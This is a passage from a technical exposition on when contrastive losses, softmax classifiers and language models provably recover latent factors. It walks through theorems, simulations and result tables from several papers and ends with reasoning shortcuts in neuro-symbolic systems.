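They tested the theory on simulated counts with five shared and five treatment factors and a piecewise linear generator. Since the theorem allows linear mixing within a block, they computed the MCC after fitting a linear map. With Poisson noise, their best version recovered the shared factors with an MCC of 0.91 and the treatment factors with 0.94. Leakage between the blocks, by the same measure, was 0.08 and 0.07. The summary score, roughly average recovery minus average leakage, was 0.85. An ordinary VAE trained without the group labels, with its latent space split afterwards, scored 0.74 with Poisson noise and 0.39 with negative binomial noise.

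In these runs the model had the correct number of factors, which no one knows for real cells. When Lopez and colleagues gave it too many treatment factors, the summary score fell steadily:

| Treatment factors in the model (true number: 5) | Sum of the two groups' objectives | Adaptive weighting of the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

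The spare treatment coordinates encoded information about the shared factors. The theorem does not rule this out, because a generator with surplus inputs is no longer invertible. With ten treatment factors and the plain sum, penalizing dependence between the blocks raised the score from 0.66 to 0.76, but a penalty four times as strong lowered it to 0.32. Capping the dependence instead, and adjusting the penalty during training to meet the cap, gave 0.77, or 0.80 with adaptive weighting.

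The real data were 33,820 leukaemia cells in which experimenters had altered the activity of 105 genes, singly or in pairs. Lopez and colleagues grouped the cells by their treatment factors and compared the groups with known biological labels, using an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Their full method scored 0.34, an earlier method called ContrastiveVI scored 0.30, and the ordinary VAE scored 0.28. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 over five runs. The overlap between the two blocks fell much more clearly, from 0.76 for the VAE to 0.34 for ContrastiveVI and 0.28 for the full method. But the full method is constrained during training to keep dependence between the blocks low, so its low overlap is only weak evidence that it found the true division between shared and treatment factors.

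## Pairs of views: when the InfoNCE loss recovers the latents

The theorems so far compare groups of data, but most contrastive training on images instead uses InfoNCE with two views of one photograph as partners, such as two random crops with altered colours. The only clue to the latents is then how the partners differ. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that this can be enough to recover every latent up to a rotation, if the partners differ in a particular way.

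### Latents on a sphere

Contrastive encoders usually scale each representation to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. Zimmermann and colleagues assume that the true latents also lie on a sphere, the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, and that they are spread uniformly over it. Given an example with latents $z$, its partner's latents $z^+$ follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a Gaussian:

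$$p(z^+ \mid z) = \frac1C\, e^{\kappa\, z\cdot z^+}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ keeps partners closer together. A partner is equally likely to lie in any direction from the original point, and every point on the sphere is a possible partner, however unlikely. The generator $f$ must be invertible, as before. The latents need not be independent, and they cannot be, because the squares of a point's coordinates on the unit sphere add up to 1.

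Write $m(z) = h(f(z))$ for the map from true latents to representation. The proof starts from what happens to InfoNCE when the number $K$ of unrelated examples grows without limit. Building on a result of Wang and Isola, Zimmermann and colleagues show that

$$L - \log K \;\to\; -\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[m(z)\cdot m(z^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_z \log \mathbb{E}_{z^-}\, e^{m(z)\cdot m(z^-)/\tau}.$$

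The first term falls when partners have similar representations (alignment), and the second falls when representations spread out (uniformity). Because the unrelated latents $z^-$ are uniform, the inner average in the second term is an integral over the sphere divided by the sphere's area. It therefore acts as the normalising constant of a probability distribution,

$$q(z^+ \mid z) = \frac{e^{m(z)\cdot m(z^+)/\tau}}{C_m(z)},$$

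and the whole limit is, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true partner distribution $p$ and the distribution $q$ that the encoder implies. Cross-entropy is lowest when $q = p$. This minimum is within reach, because $m(z) = \sqrt{\tau\kappa}\, z$ attains it. So every encoder that minimises the loss must satisfy $q = p$.

Now take logarithms of $q = p$:

$$\frac{m(z)\cdot m(z^+)}{\tau} - \log C_m(z) = \kappa\, z\cdot z^+ - \log C.$$

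Setting $z^+ = z$ removes the unknown constant. If all representations have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, which a trainable scale at the end of the network allows, then both dot products become $\kappa$ and so $C_m(z) = C$. That leaves

$$m(z)\cdot m(z^+) = \tau\kappa\; z\cdot z^+.$$

The encoder preserves dot products up to a constant factor. On a sphere, it therefore also preserves distances up to scale, since the squared distance between two unit vectors $z$ and $z^+$ is $2 - 2\,z\cdot z^+$.

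A map that preserves all dot products has to be a rotation or a reflection. To see why, take the $n$ coordinate axes. Their images under $m$ are again perpendicular and equally long, so they form a new set of axes. The position of $m(z)$ along the image of axis $i$ depends only on the dot product between $z$ and axis $i$, which is the latent $z_i$. Hence

$$h(x) = \sqrt{\tau\kappa}\, A z$$

with an orthogonal matrix $A$. Zimmermann and colleagues reach the same conclusion by differentiating, which requires a smooth encoder. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, later removed that requirement.

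Linear ICA removes the leftover matrix after time-contrastive learning, but it cannot remove the matrix $A$ here. A uniform distribution on a sphere is the same in every direction, and so is the spread of partners around an example, so a rotated set of latents fits the model equally well.

### Giving the space axes

To get rid of the rotation, one has to assume a model in which some directions differ from others. Zimmermann and colleagues replace the sphere with a convex region such as a box, keep the latents uniform on it, and let the probability of a partner fall with its distance from the example:

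$$p(z^+ \mid z) = \frac{1}{C(z)}\, e^{-\lambda\,\delta(z, z^+)}.$$

The loss must use the same distance $\delta$, so its similarity becomes $-\delta(h(x), h(x'))/\tau$ instead of a dot product. If $\delta$ comes from any norm, the three-step argument gives recovery up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If $\delta$ is an $L^\alpha$ distance with $\alpha \ge 1$ and $\alpha \neq 2$, only the order, sign and scale of the latents remain unknown.

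The exception at $\alpha = 2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, which rotation does not change. Gaussian partners belong to this exception because their density depends on squared Euclidean distance. At $\alpha = 1$, the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each latent, which rotation can change. A step of length 1 along one axis has $L^1$ length 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, with $L^1$ length 1.41. A rotated encoder would therefore assign the wrong probabilities to partners. Partners at $\alpha = 1$ follow a Laplace distribution, in which large changes tend to fall on a few latents while the rest barely move.

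### Simulations and rendered images

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorems on ten latents mixed by a neural network with three hidden layers. They measured recovery up to a linear map by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true latents that a linear regression on the representation explains. With every assumption satisfied, $R^2$ was 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for an encoder trained directly on the true latents. Applying the regression to the raw observations gave 67%, so the mixing was not severe. Drawing partners from a Gaussian or Laplace distribution instead of a von Mises-Fisher one gave 99.9%, and non-uniform latents gave 98.1% to 99.0%. The scores fell sharply only when the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the partners of a single example, so that partners no longer stood out from unrelated examples.

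Separating the latents depended more on the setup. For latents in a box, the MCC was between 98.6% and 99.9% if either the encoder's outputs also lay in a box or the loss used the correct non-Gaussian partner distribution. With neither, it fell to between 44% and 60%. Restricting the outputs to a box is probably enough on its own because a rotated box does not fit into the original one.

Results on natural data were similar. One experiment used outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, pairing frames that were 0.05 seconds apart on average. A loss that assumes Laplace-distributed changes between paired frames reached an MCC of 77%, while one that assumes Gaussian changes reached 58%. Changes between nearby frames are mostly sparse, so the Laplace assumption fits them better.

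For a harder test with known latents, Zimmermann and colleagues built 3DIdent, a dataset of 250,000 rendered images of a 3D object under a coloured spotlight. It has ten latents, with three for the object's position, three for its rotation, and one each for the object's colour, the ground's colour, the spotlight's position and the spotlight's colour.

| Partners differ by | The loss assumes | $R^2$ | MCC |
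|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian steps | Gaussian steps in a box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Laplace steps | Gaussian steps in a box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian steps | Gaussian steps, unbounded space | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian steps | von Mises-Fisher steps on a sphere | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Image augmentations | von Mises-Fisher steps on a sphere | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Supervised training scored 0.99 on both measures. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning recovers the latents even when the data severely violate the assumptions. The table supports this for the shape of the partner distribution, but not for the setup in the last row, which resembles ordinary practice. There, a normalised encoder with standard augmentations recovered less than half of the variance. The simulated violations were also mild in that they disturbed every latent to the same degree.

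### What both views share

Augmentations are designed to leave some latents unchanged. For example, changing the colours of a turtle photograph should not change the shape of the shell. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits the latents into two blocks, *content* $c$ and *style* $s$. The two views in a pair have exactly the same content, but their style may differ. Each style latent must have some chance of changing, but need not change in every pair. The latents may depend on one another, and content may cause style, as long as the joint density is smooth and positive.

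Their result is block identifiability of the content. Of three versions, the closest to contrastive practice concerns an encoder with as many outputs as there are content latents, each between 0 and 1, and the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - h(x^+)\rVert^2 - H(h(x)).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the representation, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread. On the unit cube it is at most 0, and it equals 0 when the outputs are uniform. The squared distance cannot be negative, so the objective cannot go below 0.

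An encoder can reach the minimum by applying the percentile recipe, the same recipe that was a problem for unlabelled data, to the content latents alone. Its outputs are uniform, and partners always get identical representations because they share their content. Every minimiser must therefore have these two properties. If such an encoder responded to a style latent anywhere, pairs in which that latent changes would get different representations with positive probability, so the encoder would not be a minimiser. The outputs can therefore depend only on content. They must also preserve all of it, because a smooth map that turns the content's density into a uniform one, in the same number of dimensions, has to be invertible.

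InfoNCE with many unrelated examples behaves like this objective, with its uniformity term playing the role of the entropy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore take their theorem as an explanation of why contrastive learning works. The match is not exact, because the theorem requires the number of outputs to equal the number of content latents, and nobody knows how many content latents real photographs have.

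An encoder was trained with InfoNCE on simulated data with five content and five style latents, and a nonlinear regression then predicted each block from the representation. The regression scored at least 0.98 on content in every case. On style, it scored about 0.07 when all latents were independent, but 0.80 when content influenced style, because even an encoder that keeps only content reveals whatever style can be inferred from it. When latents were dependent only within each block, the style score was 0.37, although content carried no information about style. The encoder may have treated some combinations of style latents as content, because correlated changes leave those combinations almost fixed between paired views.

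The choice of augmentation determines which latents go in which block. To study this, von Kügelgen and colleagues extended 3DIdent to seven kinds of object, with dependent latents. In the table below, the class column gives accuracy (chance is 0.14) and the other columns give nonlinear $R^2$.

| Views differ by | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
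| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Hues changed in the latents themselves | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Colour distortion removes hue, as the theorem predicts. Small crops preserve the class, since adding colour distortion to them raised accuracy to 1.00. With small crops alone, however, the encoder learned only the background colour, which seems to fit the theory less well. It had apparently used one shared latent that was enough to match partners and ignored the others, a failure known as feature suppression. The table also shows that it is hard to target a particular latent with an augmentation. Cropping should destroy position, but much of the position was still readable when cropping was combined with colour distortion.

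### A fixed latent bends the map

Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem requires every latent to vary between partners, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues' requires some never to vary. Zaliaduonis and colleagues used what they call the *diversity condition* to explain what happens to the rotation result when a latent stays fixed. The condition requires that, for almost every example, the partner distribution give some probability to every region of latent space that the data occupy. Von Mises-Fisher partners satisfy it, but partners that share a latent exactly do not.

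When some latents $u$ are fixed and the others $v$ vary, Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that no rotation minimises the standard loss. Their proof shrinks the varying latents slightly and rescales the result to unit length:

$$m_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\lVert (u, \lambda v)\rVert}, \qquad \lambda < 1.$$

If a pair has $\lVert u\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 = \tfrac12$ and its varying parts are perpendicular, the similarity of the two partners is 0.50 before shrinking and $0.5/(0.5 + 0.405)$, about 0.55, after shrinking with $\lambda = 0.9$. The alignment term improves in proportion to the shrinkage, but the uniformity term hardly changes when the shrinkage is small, so the distorted map has a lower loss. Making the encoder more flexible only makes this map easier to learn.

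They checked this with three-dimensional latents on a sphere and five generators. With full von Mises-Fisher partners, $R^2$ was at least 0.99 for all five. With the first latent fixed in each pair, $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four generators, while for the fifth it averaged 0.72 and varied widely between runs. One of the four was the identity generator, which scored 0.06 even though its observations are the latents and the encoder only had to return its input unchanged.

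Losing the varying latents does not fully explain these low scores, since an encoder that cleanly kept the one shared latent out of three should score about 0.33. The scores are probably lower because the encoder can spread that single latent over a whole sphere. Mapping it to a long, winding curve improves uniformity, but a linear regression cannot recover the latent from the curve. A linear probe would therefore miss the concept, although block identifiability permits such a curve.

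Zaliaduonis and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to draw the unrelated examples from those with the same fixed latents, which requires knowing which latents are fixed. This makes rotations optimal again, though other solutions are too. $R^2$ was then between 0.60 and 0.65 for all five generators, a large gain for the four that had failed, but the fifth's average fell. The second was to build encoders that mirror the inverse of each generator. These reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 or more, but this approach helps only when someone already knows roughly how the data arose.

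### Unequal disturbance

Real augmentations probably fall between these extremes. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, point out that a crop to a few pixels changes some latents drastically, blurring changes others moderately, and the latents that determine the class hardly move. They model this by giving each latent its own concentration $\Lambda_{ii}$:

$$p(z^+ \mid z) \propto e^{-(z^+ - z)^\top \Lambda\, (z^+ - z)},$$

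where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and the latents are again uniform on a sphere. With equal entries this is the von Mises-Fisher model. If some entries are extremely large, it approaches the split into content and style.

Their modified loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the dot product with the similarity

$$-\,(h(x') - h(x))^\top \hat\Lambda\, (h(x') - h(x))$$

and learns the diagonal matrix $\hat\Lambda$ along with the encoder. Matching the two distributions again forces an orthogonal map $A$, but now the map must also satisfy $A^\top \hat\Lambda A = \Lambda$. It can therefore mix only latents that have the same concentration. If all the concentrations differ, each latent is recovered separately, up to order and sign. Unequal disturbance thus helps in the same way that unequal variances helped with classes, provided that the loss allows for it.

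The ordinary InfoNCE loss does not account for differences in concentration between latents, and it recovers them much less well as a result. With ten latents, five at a concentration of 5 and five at 25, InfoNCE failed to recover the five at 5, which varied more ($R^2$ near 0), while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups. On images of handwritten digits generated by a trained decoder, with concentrations spread evenly from 5 to 50, AnInfoNCE reached 99.7% and InfoNCE 77.4%.

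The latents of photographs are unknown, so as a proxy Rusak and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect augmentations, such as a change in brightness, from the representation (chance is 50%). They compared this with accuracy at naming the object, using the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and the larger ones in ImageNet.

| Data | Loss | Object class (%) | Augmentations (%) |
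|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0 | 79.3 |

The new loss kept more information but made the representation worse at classification. On ImageNet, classification accuracy fell nine points while augmentation readout rose five, a tradeoff few practitioners would accept. These figures come from the layers before the *projector*, a small final network that practitioners discard after training. The theorem is about the projector's output, where ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.7% to 26.7%.

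Rusak and colleagues traced the trade-off to the augmentations. When they generated partners for the seven-object images by changing the latents according to their model, AnInfoNCE raised nonlinear recovery from 0.24 to 0.94, and models trained with either loss classified perfectly. With the usual mix of augmentations, recovery rose only from 0.51 to 0.65, and class accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.84. A single augmentation, such as colour distortion, caused no trade-off, but on CIFAR-10 using colour distortion alone cut accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%. In a test on handwritten digits, the latents of augmented partners did not follow the assumed distribution, and some formed two clusters.

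An encoder that discards style, such as brightness, may be useful for sorting photographs by object. But it is defective if the goal is to recover all the concepts behind the image, and classification accuracy, the usual benchmark, will not reveal that some are missing.

### Looser assumptions about partners

Recent work loosens some of these assumptions, though usually not all at once. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) consider partners whose distribution has an unknown shape. For example, a car in one video frame may turn left or right in the next, so its future position has two likely values with unlikely ones between them. Their method, AdaSSL, infers an extra variable from each pair, such as the direction of the turn, and uses it to adjust the first representation before comparing it with the second. A penalty stops this variable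 from just copying the second representation. They report better recovery than standard methods on numerical data, images and videos. They derive a lower bound on the mutual information between partners' representations, but do not prove that the method recovers the latents.

They also prove that a single noise level is usually the wrong model. If the true latents live in flat space and the encoder maps them onto a sphere, the curvature stretches some regions more than others. Even if partners have the same spread everywhere in latent space, their spread after encoding depends on the input, which an ordinary dot product cannot express.

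Analyses of InfoNCE also often assume that partners, taken together, have the same distribution as the data. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) drops this assumption as unrealistic. A close crop, for example, is not a typical photograph. The assumption that the latents are uniformly distributed is equally doubtful, because real data presumably form clusters, as Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) note in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*.

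Results on the shared block have been extended to more settings, perhaps because they don't require a particular partner distribution. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) lists extensions to pairs of different kinds (such as an image and a text with separate generators), views that show only some of the latents, and partly misaligned pairs. In each case, the guarantee covers what the partners share, up to an invertible map.

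### Partners from the same class

Zhang and colleagues list class labels, video frames and captions among the natural sources of pairs, so a pair need not be two views of one image. In supervised contrastive learning, any two members of a class can form a pair, so two different turtles count as a match. Applied to such pairs, the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues suggests that the encoder will recover what the members of a class have in common and lose the rest. This is an inference that they do not state, and their conditions do not strictly hold. They assume that content varies continuously, whereas a feature that all turtles share and all sharks lack may take only two values.

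The ideal InfoNCE score leads to the same conclusion without that assumption. Suppose that a partner is a random member of the example's class, and that the unrelated examples come from the whole dataset. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(x^+ \mid x)}{p(x^+)} = \sum_c \frac{p(c \mid x)\; p(c \mid x^+)}{p(c)}.$$

The right-hand side depends on a photograph only through its class probabilities. If sharks and turtles are equally common and never confused, the ratio is 2 for two photographs of the same class and 0 otherwise. Shell size varies among turtles but does not affect the ratio, so the encoder can discard it without increasing the loss. The encoder also doesn't need to separate "has a shell" from "is not sleek" if the two always occur together. An encoder that gives all members of a class the same representation, which is known as class collapse, would be optimal for this loss.

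Overlapping classes preserve more information about the latents than non-overlapping ones. In the time-segment model, for example, the class probabilities determine every $q(z_i)$ if there are enough suitable segments. Pairs drawn from the same class can then carry as much information about the latents as an ideal classifier's probabilities.

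## Ordinary classification: what a softmax classifier recovers

People who look for concepts in a trained classifier usually look at its *features*, the encoder outputs $h(x)$ just before the softmax layer. The class probabilities constrain these features only through comparisons between classes. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and these are the familiar log ratios. Leaving out the offsets,

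$$(w_k - w_l)\cdot h(x) = \log\frac{p(k \mid x)}{p(l \mid x)}.$$

If a softmax classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a shark and a 10% chance of being a turtle, the logits for the two classes differ by $\log 9$, about 2.2, whatever features the classifier uses.

### When two classifiers have to agree

Suppose that two classifiers, each with $M$ features, give the same probabilities for every photograph. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how closely their features must then agree. The log ratios are equal, so for any two classes

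$$(w_k - w_l)\cdot h(x) = (w'_k - w'_l)\cdot h'(x),$$

where the primes mark the second classifier. Choose $M$ pairs of classes and write their difference vectors as the rows of two matrices, $D$ and $D'$. Then $D\,h(x) = D'\,h'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$h'(x) = D'^{-1} D\, h(x).$$

The same matrix works for every photograph, so the two sets of features agree up to a linear map. With class offsets, the map also includes a constant shift.

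Both matrices are invertible only if the differences between class weight vectors span the $M$-dimensional feature space. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. $K$ classes give at most $K-1$ independent differences, so the condition requires at least $M+1$ classes.

The proof uses only the softmax and the dot product, so the "classes" need not be labels. Roeder and colleagues list contrastive predictive coding (a forerunner of today's InfoNCE methods) and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 as part of the same family. They also trained a small word-embedding model twice on the same text, and a fitted linear map brought the two sets of features close together.

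The diversity condition has been considered mild because randomly initialised weights satisfy it almost surely. But no initialisation can satisfy it when there are too few classes. The image network ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but the usual ImageNet task has 1,000 classes, so the weight differences span at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions.

A classifier with two features and two classes can leave one feature undetermined. Let the turtle weights be $(0,0)$ and the shark weights $(1,0)$, so that the log ratio of the shark probability to the turtle probability is $h_1$. The classifier then assigns an 88% chance of being a shark to both a photograph with features $(2, 5)$ and one with features $(2, -40)$. The second feature could measure body size in one classifier and brightness in another, and no linear map would turn one into the other. Adding a third class, say rays, with weights $(0,1)$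 fixes both features. Weights of $(2,0)$ would not, because all the weight differences would still lie along one line.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem only compares two trained networks. Connecting their features to the latents requires a model of the data in which the true log ratios are linear in the true latents. The latents are then the features of an ideal classifier, so by the theorem the features of every other ideal classifier match them up to a linear map.

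### Classes as clusters on a sphere

Reizinger and colleagues propose a data model with this property. The latents lie on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, as in the InfoNCE theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues, but they no longer have to be uniform. Each class $c$ has a fixed centre $v_c$ on the sphere, and the latents of its members cluster around that centre:

$$p(z \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}.$$

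All classes have the same concentration $\kappa$ and therefore the same normalising constant. The generator is continuous and invertible on its range.

They begin with a training method called DIET, which needs no class labels. It gives every training image its own label and trains a softmax classifier to recognise which image an augmented copy came from. With a thousand images there are a thousand weight vectors $w_i$. Write $c(i)$ for the unknown class of image $i$ and $\beta$ for a learned scale on the scores. Every image is equally common, so at the minimum of the loss

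$$\beta\,(w_i - w_j)\cdot h(x) = \kappa\,(v_{c(i)} - v_{c(j)})\cdot z.$$

We take one image from each of $d+1$ classes whose centres do not all lie in one hyperplane. Their differences give $d$ equations, which we write as $\beta W h(x) = \kappa V z$ with $V$ invertible. If the encoder has $d$ outputs, $W$ must be invertible too. Otherwise $Wh(x)$ would stay within a lower-dimensional subspace, while $Vz$ takes values in every direction as $z$ moves over the sphere. Hence $h(x) = Az$ for an invertible matrix $A$.

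The equation also shows that training groups the images by class, even though it uses no class labels. If $i$ and $j$ belong to the same class, the right-hand side is zero for every $z$, so $w_i - w_j$ is perpendicular to every feature vector. Since the features span the whole space, the weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$ must be equal.

The remaining ambiguity depends on which vectors the training procedure scales to unit length. "Rotation" in the table includes reflections.

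| Scaled to unit length | Features $h(x)$ | Weight vectors $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features and weights | rotated latents | class centres under the same rotation |
| Features only | rotated latents | rotated class centres, rescaled and shifted |
| Weights only | rotated latents, rescaled | class centres under the same rotation |
| Neither | latents under an invertible linear map | class centres under an invertible affine map |

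The case with only the weights scaled needs a further condition, which randomly placed centres satisfy once there are at least $2d$ classes.

No method can remove the rotation in this model. If we rotate all the latents and class centres together, every dot product $v_c \cdot z$ stays the same, so the rotated model fits the data equally well. Adding more classes doesn't help, just as it didn't for Gaussian latents whose means change while their variances stay fixed.

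The least plausible assumption in the DIET version is that all images of a class have the same distribution of augmented copies. A cropped and recoloured turtle photograph would then have to be as likely to resemble any other turtle photograph as the one it was made from. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be realistic.

Ordinary labels avoid the problem because a class then consists of its members. The same algebra, with class labels in place of image labels, shows that an ideal classifier's features are a linear function of the latents. The theorem requires all classes to be equally common, which Reizinger and colleagues note is often false. Their classifier has no offsets, and this restriction seems easy to remove by giving each class one, as ordinary classifiers do. The offsets would absorb the differences in frequency, and the features would then be an affine function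 of the latents.

They conclude that solving "an (almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough to recover the latents linearly. The "almost" is a substantial qualification. If sharks and rays are merged into one class, that class has two centres, and its log ratio to turtles is no longer linear in $z$. Assigning labels by coin toss gives every class the same distribution, so comparing the classes reveals nothing.

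### How well trained classifiers do

For the simulations, Reizinger and colleagues drew latents around random class centres, mixed them with an invertible network and trained a classifier on 1,000 samples. They measured linear recovery by $R^2$:

| Latents | Classes | Spread within a class | $R^2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | $\kappa = 10$ | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100 | $\kappa = 10$ | 97.2 |
| 20 | 100 | $\kappa = 10$ | 82.1 |
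| 5 | 10 | $\kappa = 10$ | 97.5 |
| 5 | 100 | $\kappa = 50$ | 65.5 |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian, not on a sphere | 99.6 |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace, not on a sphere | 85.4 |

Training on image labels gave slightly lower scores (93.0% with ten latents, for example) in all but one setting. DIET recovered the latents very poorly when there were only ten classes for 10 or 20 latents, as expected from the requirement of $d+1$ classes.

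The 65.5% at $\kappa = 50$ is a failure of estimation, since all the assumptions hold. Tightly concentrated classes hardly overlap, so a network can separate them using coarse features. The loss is then nearly minimal, and the remaining gradient is small compared with the noise in each training batch. In the DIET experiments, larger batches improved recovery.

Recovery was barely worse when Reizinger and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the labels at random. Such noise must change the ideal scores, although they argue that it should not. If two classes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, redrawing 80% of the labels at random changes these to 58% and 42%, and the log ratio falls from 2.2 to 0.3. The noise shrinks the log ratios nonlinearly, so the result shows that recovery can still work when the theorem's assumptions are moderately violated.

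They also trained classifiers on standard disentanglement datasets, using only the object category as the label. They then used a linear readout to predict the other latents and scored the predictions by their correlation with the true values.

| Dataset | Latent | From raw pixels | From a convolutional network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
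| Shapes 3D | viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs) | horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| smallNORB | elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The theorem does not explain these impressive numbers. dSprites has three categories (square, ellipse and heart), and the network had 512 features. Every shape also appears at every position, so position has the same distribution in all three classes, and an ideal classifier could discard it. The network probably kept position more because of how convolutional networks process images than because it was trained to compare classes. An untrained network would have been a useful control.

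Reizinger and colleagues did include this control for ImageNet photographs that human annotators had marked for factors such as pose, texture and brightness. Linear readouts from two standard classifiers predicted most of the factors significantly better than chance, though "darker" and "brighter" could also be predicted from untrained networks or raw pixels. Above-chance accuracy is a much weaker result than linear recovery, and Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated factors are probably not the true latents.

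### Language models as classifiers

Most language models are softmax classifiers too. The input is the text so far, and the classes are *tokens*, the words and word fragments that may come next. The features $h(x)$ are called embeddings here, and a token's weight vector $w_y$ is called its unembedding.

A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the model has features, so there are enough classes. But the unembedding differences may still not span the feature space, and two models may have different numbers of features. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem that covers both cases.

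Suppose a model has three features but all differences between unembeddings lie in a plane. The part of $h(x)$ perpendicular to the plane has zero dot product with every difference, so it could be any function of the text, however nonlinear, without changing the predictions. Likewise, if the embeddings lie in a plane, the part of an unembedding perpendicular to it has no effect on predictions. According to the theorem, two models give the same next-token probabilities exactly when the parts that affect predictions have the same dimension and are related by invertible linear maps.

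This dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity, depends only on the probabilities. It is the rank of a table with one row for each text and one column for each token, where each entry is the log ratio of that token's probability to the probability of a fixed reference token. If the effective complexity equals the number of features in both models, we recover the result of Roeder and colleagues.

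The theorem helps to settle which linear patterns all equivalent models share. In some models, for instance, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". As far as predictions are concerned, this means that for every text $s$

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

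with one constant $\beta$. The equation mentions only probabilities, so if it holds in one model it holds in every equivalent one. The vectors themselves need to be parallel only in the directions that affect predictions.

A similar result holds for questions about a text. For example, if the embedding of a text followed by "Is the text written in English?" is an affine function of the embedding of the text alone, a linear readout from the text's embedding can give the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". If this affine relation uses only the directions that affect predictions, either all equivalent models have it or none do.

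Researchers have often found parallel differences in plots of whole embeddings and unembeddings, which the theorem does not guarantee. Trained models are therefore more orderly than their predictions require. Marconato and colleagues suggest that developers may happen to choose a number of features that satisfies the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm may favour orderly solutions, but they do not test either explanation. They also note that a softmax gives every possible string a nonzero probability, but many strings never occur in real text, so no model of this kind fits the data exactly. Because their analysis does not involve latent concepts, it cannot show that a linear direction in a language model represents a concept.

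### Correct labels, wrong concepts

The ambiguity can be more severe than a linear map when there are few labels and the concepts are discrete. In some neuro-symbolic systems, a network extracts named concepts from an image, and a fixed logical rule turns them into a label. The training data usually include the labels but not the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the resulting problem of *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model predicts the correct labels from the wrong concepts.

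The simplest example is the rule $y = a \text{ XOR } b$, which makes the label 1 if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true. Negating both concepts never changes the label, because $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$ becomes $(1,1)$. A network that always reads both $a$ and $b$ the wrong way round therefore still classifies perfectly. In an experiment in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), the concepts were handwritten zeros and ones and the label was their XOR. In 11 of 20 runs, the network learned to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

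Comparing the two classes would not have helped. If all four combinations are equally common, $a$ and $b$ are each true in half of the examples with label 0 and half of those with label 1. The concepts are also dependent within each class, because the value of one determines the value of the other. The XOR label therefore lacks both properties that the time-segment theorems rely on.

The swapped network still meets the standard of element-wise identifiability, because each of its outputs is an invertible relabelling of one true concept. Only the names are wrong, but names matter in a neuro-symbolic system because people use them to write the rules and interpret the network's explanations.

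Other shortcuts mix concepts together. In the driving example of Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network can report "red light" whenever either one is present, and the car will still stop whenever it should. Suppose the same network is then used in an ambulance, which may proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When there is a pedestrian, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance doesn't stop.

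### Counting the shortcuts

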